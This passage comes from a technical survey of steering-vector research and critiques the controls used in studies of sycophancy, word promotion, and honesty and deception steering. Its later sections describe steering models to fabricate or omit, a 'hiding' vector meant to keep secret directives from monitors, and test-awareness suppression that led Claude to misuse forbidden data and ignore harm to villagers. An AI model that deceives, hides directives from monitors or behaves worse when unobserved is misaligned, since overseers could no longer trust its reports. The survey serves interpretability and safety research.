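Three human raters judged whether each of the models' written answers stated the correct fact. Steering gave DeepSeek a net gain of 11 correct answers out of 64 when the user was mistaken, and it did no harm when the user was right. Qwen, which had looked better on answer scores, gained only one correct answer with mistaken users. The study also used a language model to compare written answers under the real vector with those under all the control directions, but the model's judgments agreed too poorly with the human ratings for the comparison to be reliable.

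Other work also suggests that vectors against sycophancy act on agreement in general. The steering direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) overlapped almost equally with the activation patterns for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Aamir and Bin Adil steered two models toward personas marked by doubt or scrutiny, using vectors not trained on sycophancy data. They report that this achieved 68 to 98 percent of the reduction in sycophancy that contrastive activation addition did. Unlike contrastive activation addition, the persona vectors also preserved accuracy when the user was right. The persona vectors were largely independent of the sycophancy direction, so a direction can be far from the targeted vector and still produce most of its effect, even though random directions equally far away do not.

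Comparing two meaningful directions can separate effects that a random control can't. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares steering Gemma-3 along Li and colleagues' truthful direction with steering it along a separate sycophancy direction. The truthful direction improved the model's accuracy both before and after a user objected, but hardly changed how often the model gave in. The sycophancy direction made the model give in much less often, with little effect on accuracy.

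## Steering vectors that may only promote certain words

A steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy might only make answers start with "No", and a refusal vector might only make the opening words of stock refusals more likely. Such vectors would still outperform random directions, so detecting them requires other tests, which are based on how a model turns activations into words.

### How a vector makes a word likelier

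Scores are dot products with the final activation $h$, so adding $\alpha v$ at the very end of the network changes the score of a token with unembedding direction $u_t$ by $\alpha\,(u_t \cdot v)$, if one ignores normalisation for now. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Steering therefore multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens $t$ and $s$ by

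$$e^{\alpha\,(u_t - u_s)\cdot v}.$$

Only differences matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Imagine a model that is partway through a maths problem and has four possible next words. The vector has a dot product of 2 with the direction for "wait" and 0 with the others, and the strength is 4:

| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
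|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 66.4% | 8 | 11.2% |
| so | 7 | 24.4% | 7 | 4.1% |
| then | 6 | 9.0% | 6 | 1.5% |
| wait | 2 | 0.2% | 10 | 83.1% |

A word that had about a 1 in 600 chance is now by far the most likely. The effect also sets in abruptly, as the probability of "wait" would be about 1 percent at a strength of 1, 8 percent at 2 and 40 percent at 3.

The same constant push can look selective. If "the" had led "wait" by 12 points instead of 6, "wait" would still be 4 points behind after steering and have less than a 2 percent chance of being chosen. The model would then write "wait" mainly where the word was already fairly plausible, as we would also expect if the vector represented doubt.

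### Between the steered layer and the output

Models rescale the final activation before computing the scores. In a common version, they divide it by its root mean square $s(h)$ and multiply each component by a learned weight $\gamma$:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{(\gamma \odot u_t)\cdot h}{s(h)},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. The direction that raises a token's score is therefore $\gamma \odot u_t$ rather than $u_t$. On Gemma 3 4B, the two have a cosine of 0.81.

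Steering also changes $s(h)$. If the activation has length 100 and the researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 75, the new length is 125, and all existing scores shrink by a fifth. In the example, this shrinkage alone would raise the probability of "wait" from about 0.16 to 0.50 percent, even if the vector favoured no word.

Some neurons change a model's confidence without promoting particular words. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which write to directions that the output matrix almost ignores. These neurons lengthen the activation, which makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top choice. When the researchers held the normalisation scale fixed, the neurons' effect on prediction error fell sharply. A logit lens would miss this mechanism because it shows only which words are favoured.

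Steering at an earlier layer $\ell$ adds a further complication. The final activation becomes

$$h'_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{final}} + \alpha v + \sum_{k > \ell} \Delta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in layer $k$'s output in response to the steering. The direct effect of $\alpha v$ remains, but the other terms can reinforce it, cancel it or outweigh it. The more layers remain, the less $u_t \cdot v$ reveals about the outcome.

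### Three tests

The logit lens is the test that needs the least compute, but the top words it gives for a vector may describe the vector without explaining how it works. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that a vector for safe behaviour favoured words for caution in several languages, but a model can pick the safer option without writing any of them. The logit lens gave no readable words for the vectors from the study's other tasks. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), the top words for a concealment vector were about system prompts and following instructions.

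A stronger test splits the vector into parts parallel and perpendicular to the target word's output direction, but the parallel part can fail simply because it is short. In the last-layer results of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, the parallel part was only 7 to 17 percent as long as the whole vector and switched the model to the target tool in 0 to 7 percent of cases. When stretched to the whole vector's length, it succeeded in 93 to 100 percent, so its failure at the original length doesn't rule out word promotion. The perpendicular part, which was already almost as long as the whole vector, succeeded in only 0 to 17 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 97 percent for the whole vector. Both parts were probably needed because the parallel part made the new tool's name more likely while the perpendicular part made the old one less likely.

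One can also steer with the output direction itself, applied at the same layer as the original vector and scaled to the same length. If the original vector works only by promoting certain words, the output direction should work at least as well.

### Steering at the last layer

The tool-calling study ran these tests at several depths. Its models chose among 15 tools. The researchers averaged the activations from two example requests for each tool, subtracted one tool's average from another's, and added the difference at the last token of a new prompt, just before the model wrote a tool's name. The table gives the number of successful switches among 210 ordered pairs of tools, using names with different first tokens. The output direction here is the difference between the two names' first-token directions, and every vector has the same length at a given layer:

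| Model | Depth | Steering vector | Output part removed | Output direction alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| | 79% | 184 | 46 | 210 | 1 |
| | 100% | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69% | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| | 80% | 183 | 147 | 175 | 2 |
| | 100% | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| | 71% | 160 | 130 | 197 | 1 |
| | 100% | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

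At the last layer, word promotion explains almost all of the steering effect. The output direction alone switched every pair, and removing it from the steering vector left at most two switches. The vector also beat random directions by a huge margin at this layer too, so using random directions as the only control would not have revealed this explanation.

In the original list, four tool names began with "get". Steering at the last layer changes only the next token, so pushing a weather request toward get_news raises the score of "get", which the model was about to write anyway. The model then finishes the name as get_weather. None of the eight main models ever switched between two of these four tools.

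Promoting a word can also improve a model's performance. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, that raise accuracy on maths problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed over half the accuracy gap between the original model and full training. Its top word under the logit lens was "To", and it raised the probability of "To" mainly at the start of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

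On Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector raised accuracy less and aligned only weakly with any single word, but it mostly promoted "Step" at the start of the answer. Adding "Step" to the prompt also raised accuracy, and under greedy decoding it raised it more than the vector did. Adding the promoted word to the text is an easy control for any vector that seems to act through an opening phrase.

### Steering in the middle of the network

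The tool-calling results are very different at the shallowest layer shown for each model. There, most of the switches remained after the output part of the steering vector was removed, and the output direction alone produced far fewer switches than the steering vector. In a stricter version on the original list, the researchers removed the output directions of all 15 tools. Between 92 and 100 percent of the switches remained at these layers, but almost none remained at the last layer. The researchers had chosen these layers because the steering vector's lead was largest there, but the steering vector kept its lead when they tested other requests.

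So the middle-layer vector works through the later layers rather than by sending the tool's name straight to the output. It must still eventually raise the name's score for the model to write it. The later layers could be responding either to a representation of the needed tool or to an early form of its name. The model appears to use something similar on its own. When the researchers copied the difference between two requests' activations from one run into another, the part along the steering vector had 30 to 84 percent of the effect of the full difference.

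Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, reject word promotion as the explanation for a vector that makes a model backtrack, or abandon one line of reasoning and try another. To build the vector, they marked the backtracking in 300 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, took activations at layer 10 of 32 from roughly 8 to 13 tokens earlier, and subtracted the average activation. They built a second vector by running the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which the reasoning model was made. Both vectors increased backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

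To test for word promotion, they averaged the vector's logit-lens scores over the set $B$ of tokens containing "wait" or "but":

$$\text{backtracking score} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} u_t \cdot v.$$

The layer-10 vector from the base model had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers did, but they steered less effectively. This is good evidence that the layer-10 vector does not promote these words directly, though the 22 layers that follow could still convert it into something that promotes "wait". That possibility is harder to dismiss because the study measures success by how often the model writes "wait" or "hmm". Ward and colleagues found that this count agreed acceptably with GPT-4o's and people's judgments of backtracking, but the count and the judgments could disagree if a vector promoted the words themselves.

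Word promotion could also explain their other results. Random noise noticeably increased the use of "wait", though much less than the vector did. The vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. A constant push toward one word produces the same pattern, as the example above shows, though Ward and colleagues take it as a hint that several signals combine to trigger backtracking. The base model's failure to respond seems to count against word promotion, but "wait" may be so unlikely in that model to begin with that the same push isn't enough.

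Sinii and colleagues show how a steering vector can promote words through a later layer. The vector they trained for Qwen's second-to-last layer kept over half its gain when it bypassed the final layer's attention module, but when it bypassed the whole final layer, its gain fell to about that of the last-layer vector. Much of its effect therefore depended on the final MLP, which a logit lens on the vector would leave out. The vector still changed word choice, favouring "To", words for process such as "calculations" over "solution", and symbols that begin comments in Python code.

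The vectors trained at every layer except the last changed the final activation in similar ways, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between any two average changes. The last-layer vector's average change had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. The last-layer vector therefore works differently, but the others may also act by promoting words, only different ones.

### When alignment with the target word predicts success

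*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) seems to contradict the middle-layer results. Billa built 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, and applied the logit lens to the model's activations at every layer to measure how often the correct answer ranked first. Billa then steered toward one of the answers with a difference-in-means vector and measured how much that answer's probability rose. In five models, a set's best logit-lens accuracy predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

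Steering generally failed at layers where the answer could not be read with the logit lens. A trained probe classified the answers with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a steering vector from London to Paris had no effect at layer 13 of 26, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

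Billa explains the correlation with an approximation. If $C$ turns an activation into token scores, then

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d),$$

so a steering direction $d$ works when $C(d)$ favours the target word. This is the derivation for the last layer applied to the whole network, which leaves out the response of the later layers. It also matters that Billa measured success by the probability of a single word. By that measure, a vector can succeed only by promoting the word.

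Part of the correlation comes from sets where both accuracy and effect were close to zero. Among sets with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Odd and even numbers were one exception. Their logit-lens accuracy was 0.27, but the vector ranked the token "odd" 13,440th, and steering failed. Gender was another exception, as the vector favoured "she" but the effect was tiny. Billa suggests that the probability of "she" could not rise much because it was already about 0.4. This explanation is unconvincing because a given increase in a word's score changes its probability most when that probability is near one half.

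Differences in layer and task explain most of the apparent conflict between the studies. In all of them, vectors near the output promote words. In both Billa and *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steering in the first half of the network does little, at least to the choice of the next word. Their results differ at about 50 to 70 percent of the depth, where tool vectors worked without their output part but Billa's factual vectors mostly did nothing. A model choosing a tool has already read the request and the list of tools, whereas a factual answer may not yet exist in a form that steering can change. Ward and colleagues count words over a long piece of reasoning, which gives an early change more time to show.

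The tool results contradict Billa's principle as a general rule, because a middle-layer vector can succeed with almost no alignment to the target word. Steering also worked at the middle layer in Billa's own refusal experiment, which suggests that the principle applies mainly to one-word answers.

Indirect evidence also links steering vectors to the vocabulary. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's unembedding directions to another's. They used no steering vectors to fit the map, but it could transfer vectors for sycophancy and other behaviours from small Llama 3 models to a larger one. The vectors must therefore share some structure with the output vocabulary. They need not work by promoting particular words, because the map could also transfer structure that the models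 use for other purposes.

### Answer letters

In a multiple-choice test, the word to promote may be a single letter. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets on two chat models. Each question had two options, (A) and (B), one of which showed the behaviour of interest. The researchers measured

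$$m = \text{score of the intended letter} - \text{score of the other letter}$$

at several steering strengths, and called the slope of $m$ against strength the steerability.

Suppose that a vector raises the intended answer by 1 unit per unit of strength, whatever its letter, and also raises "A" relative to "B" by 3. The slope is then 4 when the intended answer is (A) and −2 when it is (B). On a balanced test the average slope is 1, which matches the effect on the behaviour, but the vector lowers the intended answer on half the questions. If most of the intended answers were (A), the average would come mostly from the letter effect.

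The real results resemble this example. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions, and the letter of the intended answer often explained much of the variation in the effect. The favoured letter differed between datasets. For instance, it was B in one about corrigibility and A in one about awareness of being a language model. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", the models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes". Since (A) labels the first option and (B) the second, an apparent bias toward a letter may be a bias toward a position.

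Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in the data used to build the vectors, so a fixed "A minus B" component should have cancelled out. They describe the bias as a difference in how easily a model can be steered toward each answer, and correcting for the letter the model prefers when it isn't steered would not remove it. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

Some of the rest may come from behaviours that no single direction captures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 of these binary-choice datasets and found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences of individual examples pointed in similar directions. Vectors built from seven prompt styles pointed in different directions but performed similarly, so a vector's good performance doesn't show that it is the model's own representation.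 Panickssery and colleagues also tested their sycophancy vector on free text, which avoids the letter problem.

### Common and rare words

A vector can also favour common or rare words in general. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that a constant vector added during the final normalisation of GPT-2 and BERT pushes predictions toward common words. Removing it from the smallest GPT-2 raised the KL divergence between the model's average predictions and real word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest versions, the divergence rose only to 0.17, so the frequency information in those models must come mainly from elsewhere.

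In many newer models, a few components of the final activation play a similar role. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined components that have extreme values on most inputs. Pythia-12B has 36 of these out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 percent and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting 36 random components to zero changed almost nothing. The pattern held in five of the eight models, but in two others the extreme components hardly affected accuracy.

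Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, reduce the effect to a single direction. They use least squares to find a vector $d$ for which the scores $u_t \cdot d$ come as close as possible to the logarithm of each token's frequency $f_t$, up to a constant. Such a direction exists in all the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models they examined. If $\beta$ is the length of $d$, then adding $\alpha v$ to the activation just before the output matrix changes the model's reliance on word frequency by

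$$\Delta\lambda = \frac{\alpha\,(v \cdot d)}{\beta^2},$$

and this part of the vector multiplies each token's relative probability by about $f_t^{\Delta\lambda}$. Take one word that makes up 1 in 100 tokens and another that makes up 1 in 100,000. If $\Delta\lambda$ is −0.5, the rare word gains on the common one by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32.

A vector with such a component could make text seem more technical, more creative or more hesitant without representing any of these qualities. It could also improve a benchmark score. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when Liu and colleagues weakened the frequency component, and worse when they strengthened it or added matched random directions. A difference in means can easily include this component, because models rely more on word frequency when the context is short or vague. If one set of prompts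 is more specific than the other, their average activations will probably differ along $d$.

A random vector will almost never point far along $d$, so this explanation needs its own control. A researcher can steer with $d$ alone, at a strength that gives the same KL divergence on neutral text as the vector under test, and compare the effects. The reverse test is to remove the frequency effect and see how much of the behaviour remains. Subtracting the part of $v$ along $d$ may not be enough for this, because the remaining vector can still raise common words on average. Stolfo and colleagues offer a stricter method, which they used on individual neurons. They correct the scores themselves:

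$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l')\cdot q}{\lVert q \rVert^2}\, q.$$

Here $l$ and $l'$ are the token scores before and after the intervention, and $q$ is the tokens' log frequencies minus their average. The corrected scores $\tilde{l}$ have the same overall tilt toward common words as $l$, so any remaining change in behaviour must come from something other than a shift in that tilt.

The sign of a vector's frequency component doesn't always show whether the vector moves a model's predictions toward real word frequencies. One neuron in Pythia-410M did so even though its output weights suppressed common words. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model had been predicting common words too often. Researchers should therefore check both the vector's alignment with $d$ and how steering changes the words the model predicts.

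## Steering toward honesty, deception or concealment

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, distinguish honesty (asserting what one believes) from truthfulness (asserting what is true). A vector can make a model's answers more accurate without making it more honest, for example by improving its recall. A model that says false things under steering may be lying, playing a character, responding to the vector as it would to an instruction, or too disrupted to answer well. Testing random vectors can show whether disruption explains the false answers, but it can't distinguish between the other explanations, so a claim about honesty also needs evidence about what else the vector changes.

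### Early honesty steering

Zou and colleagues built an honesty vector from the contrast between an honest and a dishonest person, which later researchers also used to train deception probes. They took the differences between paired activations and kept the first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Adding the vector made a model answer correctly despite a prompt to lie, and subtracting it made an honest model give a false answer about the world's highest mountain.

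For a larger test, they switched to the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" and measured multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA:

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed honesty vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Finetuned adapter | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector, recomputed for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |

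The fixed vector beat activation addition, an earlier steering method, by only 0.4 points on the smaller model and 3.6 on the larger one. The contrast vector produced the biggest gains. The model processes each question and answer under both instructions, and the method adds a quarter of the difference in activations at every third layer from the eighth or tenth onward. The vector therefore carries the instructions' effect on the answer the model is scoring. It may work as an amplified instruction, which would make it useful for getting a model to comply but weak evidence of an internal variable for honesty. Repeating the procedure with an unrelated pair of instructions, such as "Give a formal answer" and "Give an informal answer", would show how much of the gain depends on truthfulness.

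Zou and colleagues compared their methods with no steering and with activation addition. They say that asking for truthful answers in the prompt was ineffective, but give no figure. They did not test random vectors for honesty, including on TruthfulQA, although they did for memorisation. Without steering, a model completed 89.3 percent of famous quotations exactly, compared with 85.4 or 87.4 percent with random vectors. Subtracting the two memorisation vectors lowered the rate to 47.6 and 37.9 percent.

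A gain in general competence is another possible explanation. Training the adapter for honesty also raised the 13B model's average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks that are not designed to elicit misconceptions. Zou and colleagues argue that the models knew many of the answers they got wrong on TruthfulQA, because a direction read from the activations picked the right answer much more often than the models did. But the benchmark counts the most probable answer as the model's choice, and a common misconception can be probable text even if the model isn't trying to make anyone believe it.

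In the same paper, adding a happiness vector to Llama 2 13B Chat raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100 percent, so the vector's effects go beyond its label. If Zou and colleagues had named the vector "compliance", this result would have seemed to confirm the name.

### Deception among fifty behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including a group of misaligned ones such as deception, manipulation, sycophancy and hallucination. For each behaviour, they steered with the average activation on prompts that encourage it, minus the average on prompts for the opposite or neutral behaviour. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100, and the misaligned group averaged 71.3 with steering and 69.4 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Bas and Novak count deception among the most steerable behaviours,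 but they report averages only for the whole group.

The study compared steering with prompting but not with a random or unrelated vector. This matters because the steered answers were poor. Across all 50 behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 versus about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question 44.0 versus about 80. A badly disrupted model will make things up, so the damage could account for some of the increase in hallucination, which was over 60 points relative to prompting. Deception scores could rise for the same reason if the judge treats false or evasive answers as deceptive.

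Ratings of the target behaviour usually rose at low strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. This is evidence against damage as the full explanation, because ratings produced by damage alone would be expected to keep rising for longer. The study could have tested this with little extra work, because for every behaviour it already had 49 vectors built for something else. For example, the judge could have rated deception in the answers steered toward pirates or vegans, which would have shown how much deception it finds under any strong vector.

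### Detecting deception and controlling it

A direction that detects a property well may steer a model poorly. In another experiment by Zou and colleagues, on how desirable a situation is, logistic regression found the direction with the highest classification accuracy, but adding it hardly changed the model's text.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested detecting and controlling deception together on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt states a fact that the user then asks about, so ignorance can't explain a false answer. In the instructed setting, the prompt also tells the model to answer honestly, to fabricate (say something false) or to omit relevant information. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt only gives the model a reason to deceive. In one case, the model compiles a factory's safety log, and reporting an injury will bring heavy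 fines.

Detection transferred better from spontaneous answers to instructed ones than the other way around. At layer 35, a probe trained on spontaneous answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed answers reached 0.893 on spontaneous ones, a somewhat optimistic figure because Luikham chose the token position that transferred best. Probes trained on instructed answers to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty failed on spontaneous answers, where they identified 16 percent of the fabrications and labelled most answers honest.

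For steering, Luikham computed differences in means for each setting and each kind of deception, using activations at the last token of the prompt, and applied them at layers 19 to 32. GPT-4.1 mini rated how much the answers fabricated or omitted, from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings at a strength of 1, with the range for six random vectors:

| Prompt | Steering | Rating for | Unsteered | Instructed vector | Spontaneous vector | Random vectors |
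|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to deceive | Toward deception | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| | | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
| | Away from it | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| | | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
| Told to be honest | Toward deception | Fabrication | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |
| | | Omission | 2.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 |
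| Told to deceive | Away from it | Fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
| | | Omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 |

Both vectors beat all the random ones in every row, mostly by a wide margin. The margin is narrow where the model had seldom fabricated, so Luikham also separately examined the spontaneous answers that had scored at least 50 for fabrication. Subtracting the instructed vector brought 96.6 percent of them below 50, and subtracting the spontaneous vector did so for 86.2 percent (consistent with 28 and 25 of 29 answers). Random vectors did so for 35 percent on average. Answers chosen for their high scores are likely to score lower after any disturbance, and without the random vectors one might have credited that drop to the deception vectors.

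The random vectors were as long as the deception vectors but disturbed the model less. On Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity was 4.8 without steering, 5.1 to 5.3 with random vectors and 7.3 to 9.1 with the deception vectors in the table. Even at a strength of 1.5, random vectors raised perplexity only to about 6 and left ratings below 9 when the prompt asked for honesty. A disturbance as large as the deception vectors caused is therefore unlikely to explain a rise to 78, though Luikham didn't test random vectors that disturbed the model that much.

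Instruction-following is a more serious alternative explanation for the instructed vector's effect. At the end of the prompt, the model has read an instruction to deceive or to be honest but has not yet answered. The difference between its activations in the two cases may encode only the instruction, and adding that difference to another prompt's activations may have the same effect as writing the instruction in that prompt. This would explain why the vector works so well on spontaneous prompts, without implying that the model uses the same mechanism when it deceives unprompted. One could test this by comparing the effect of subtracting the vector with that of adding "Answer questions honestly" to those prompts.

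The spontaneous vector can't encode such an instruction, because its prompts contain none. Yet a probe trained and tested at the last prompt token detected spontaneous deception with a balanced accuracy of only 0.530, so the activations that gave the better steering vectors were nearly useless for detection. Luikham concludes that the best place to read deception differs from the best place to steer it. The last prompt token may still carry some information, since the probe's AUROC was 0.604 and an average over many examples can pick up a small difference that a classifier can't use reliably on single cases.

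Vectors taken from the answers, where probes work best, were less reliable for steering. Subtracting the answer-derived spontaneous fabrication vector *raised* the fabrication rating on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 20.4. It also raised perplexity to 44, so it may mainly have damaged the model's output.

Luikham takes the similarity between the two settings' directions as evidence of a shared deception component. On answer tokens at layer 35, the cosine similarity between them was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. At the last prompt token, where the successful steering vectors came from, the similarities at that layer were only 0.052 and 0.008. The component shared by the answer tokens therefore doesn't readily explain why steering transfers. If the vectors were also nearly perpendicular at the layers used for steering, then two quite different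 vectors had similar effects on omission, and there is no particular reason to call either one the direction for deception.

When Luikham checked the omission ratings by hand, the judge had sometimes penalised answers for leaving out details the user didn't need. A vector that only made answers shorter could therefore have raised the omission rating. Fabrication is harder to explain this way, because shortening an answer doesn't make it false.

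### A vector extracted as hiding

*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* studies models that receive a secret directive in their system prompt, such as always recommending an invented cryptocurrency called StableLedger Coin. The researchers built a "hiding" vector for the model MiniMax-M2.5 from pairs of prompts with the same directive. One prompt in each pair also forbade phrases such as "based on my instructions" and "system prompt" and told the model to reason from its own knowledge. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two prompts at the first token of the model's written reasoning. Harmless and harmful directives gave similar vectors (cosine similarity 0.804), so they combined them.

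The prompts suggest that the vector represents something narrower than hiding. They differ in whether the model may talk about its instructions, and a model can obey that rule while making its aim obvious. The reversed vector's top words under the logit lens also suggest this narrower meaning, since they are about system prompts and following instructions. These words appear from about layer 30 of 62, and the vector itself pushes against them. No word for secrecy or for the content of a directive stood out.

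Steering gave more direct evidence. When the model was not banned from mentioning the system prompt, it wrote in its reasoning that the prompt told it to recommend StableLedger Coin. Adding the vector at layer 44 removed this reference, but the model still recommended the coin. Under the ban, the model normally did not mention its instructions, but subtracting the vector made it recite both the secret directive and the other instructions in the prompt. Subtracting a vector for keeping one goal secret should mainly have exposed that goal, so the researchers reinterpreted the vector as "do not reference the system prompt".

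The researchers also used selfIE, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt and has the model describe it. The reversed vector produced descriptions of systems of rules, which fits the new interpretation. The vector in the hiding direction produced descriptions of the mind shaping the world or, at a higher strength, a repeated sentence about belonging to a minority. Both the harmless and harmful vectors produced this repetition, which the researchers take as a sign that the two share a direction. But steering too hard also commonly causes repetition, and none of these descriptions mentions concealment.

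A larger experiment with 480 answers measured what the vector conceals. A keyword detector looked for references to instructions, and a second language model read the reasoning and judged whether a secret directive was at work:

| Strength | Keyword detector | Language model monitor | Obeyed a harmful directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 43.8% | 92.5% | 88% |
| 0 | 37.5% | 94.4% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 21.9% | 91.9% | 69% |

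Raising the vector from its lowest to its highest strength halved the detected references but barely changed the monitor's verdicts. This is strong evidence against concealment in the ordinary sense, although the monitor's rate was so close to 100 percent that it could have missed a moderate effect. The same monitor flagged 42.5 percent of MiniMax's reasoning when there was no directive. Obedience to harmful directives also fell, but the sample was too small to tell whether the vector caused this.

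Even interpreting the vector as "do not refer to the system prompt" may overstate its effect. The keyword detector counts fixed phrases, and the vector lowers the scores of words in those phrases. Suppressing those words alone could produce the same drop in the count, and the study didn't test this by removing the words' output directions from the vector.

The researchers repeated the work on Qwen3-14B with a plan fixed in advance and a random vector of the same length. For harmful directives, the detector found references in 7.5 percent of answers without steering, 6.5 percent with the hiding vector and 12.5 percent with the random one. They conclude that the suppression is specific to the hiding direction, because the hiding vector's result differed significantly from the random vector's (p = 0.019). But the hiding vector's reduction of one percentage point from the unsteered rate was not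 significant. The difference between the two vectors comes mostly from the random vector's increase of five percentage points, and another random vector might have behaved differently.

Their other positive result is a trend across strengths of −1, 0 and 1, in which references fall by 3.25 points per unit. Only one or two points of the total 6.5-point fall occur between 0 and 1, so most of the trend comes from the increase when the vector is reversed. The random vector caused an increase of about the same size. In a separate test at a strength of −1.5, references rose from 10.8 to 18.8 percent, while a random vector of the same length gave 17.5 percent. The researchers accept that this effect comes from the size of the push. The same explanation weakens the reverse-steering evidence from MiniMax, where they ran no random vector. The instructions MiniMax recited fit the words the vector makes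 more likely, but a strong push in another direction might also have made the model less likely to obey the ban.

In a final check, probes trained to tell harmless from harmful directives in prompts without the ban still separated them perfectly in prompts with it. The researchers infer that the ban changes how the model expresses a directive but not whether it represents it. They concede that a model must represent a directive to obey it. The directive is also still in the prompt, so only a failure of the probes would have been surprising.

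### Suppressing test-awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports steering experiments in which researchers suppressed directions related to test-awareness and checked whether the model behaved worse. Some directions were features from a sparse autoencoder, and others came from contrasting prompts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* gives an example of such prompts, in which the text introduces a scenario as either fictional or real.

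Suppressing these directions consistently made the model mention tests less often, but increased misaligned behaviour only in some cases. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on this line of research, reports an increase of 0 to 8 percent after subtracting a test-awareness vector, but gives no figure for a control. In a further experiment, another AI model tested Claude in 50 scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic compared the results with those from suppressing random autoencoder features at the same strength. The strongest effects "significantly exceeded" the random ones, but the card shows the difference only in a plot, without a number.

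Random features are a better control than random vectors in one respect, because they are directions that the model's activations use. But comparing the strongest of several tested effects with the whole range of random effects favours the vectors under test. Comparing a probe's best layer with a random vector at a single layer favours the probe in the same way.

Anthropic also raises an "uninteresting explanation", that a vector might combine test-awareness with a direction for ethical behaviour. Suppressing the vector would then make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to represent ethics. A comparison with random features can't rule it out, since they would rarely contain an ethical component.

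One of the two most effective directions, a feature for "fake or suspicious content", raises a similar doubt. Suppressing it mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, as might happen if it had become less suspicious in general. In one scenario, the normal model refused to train on user data marked "DO NOT USE", citing the warning and the lack of consent. The published excerpt of the refusal doesn't mention a test. With the feature suppressed, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In another scenario, about a polluting mine, the normal model said it seemed to be in a test, and the steered model kept production going as villagers fell ill. Suppressing the feature in situations the model takes to be real would separate a general loss of suspicion from a loss of test-awareness, because the latter should change little there.

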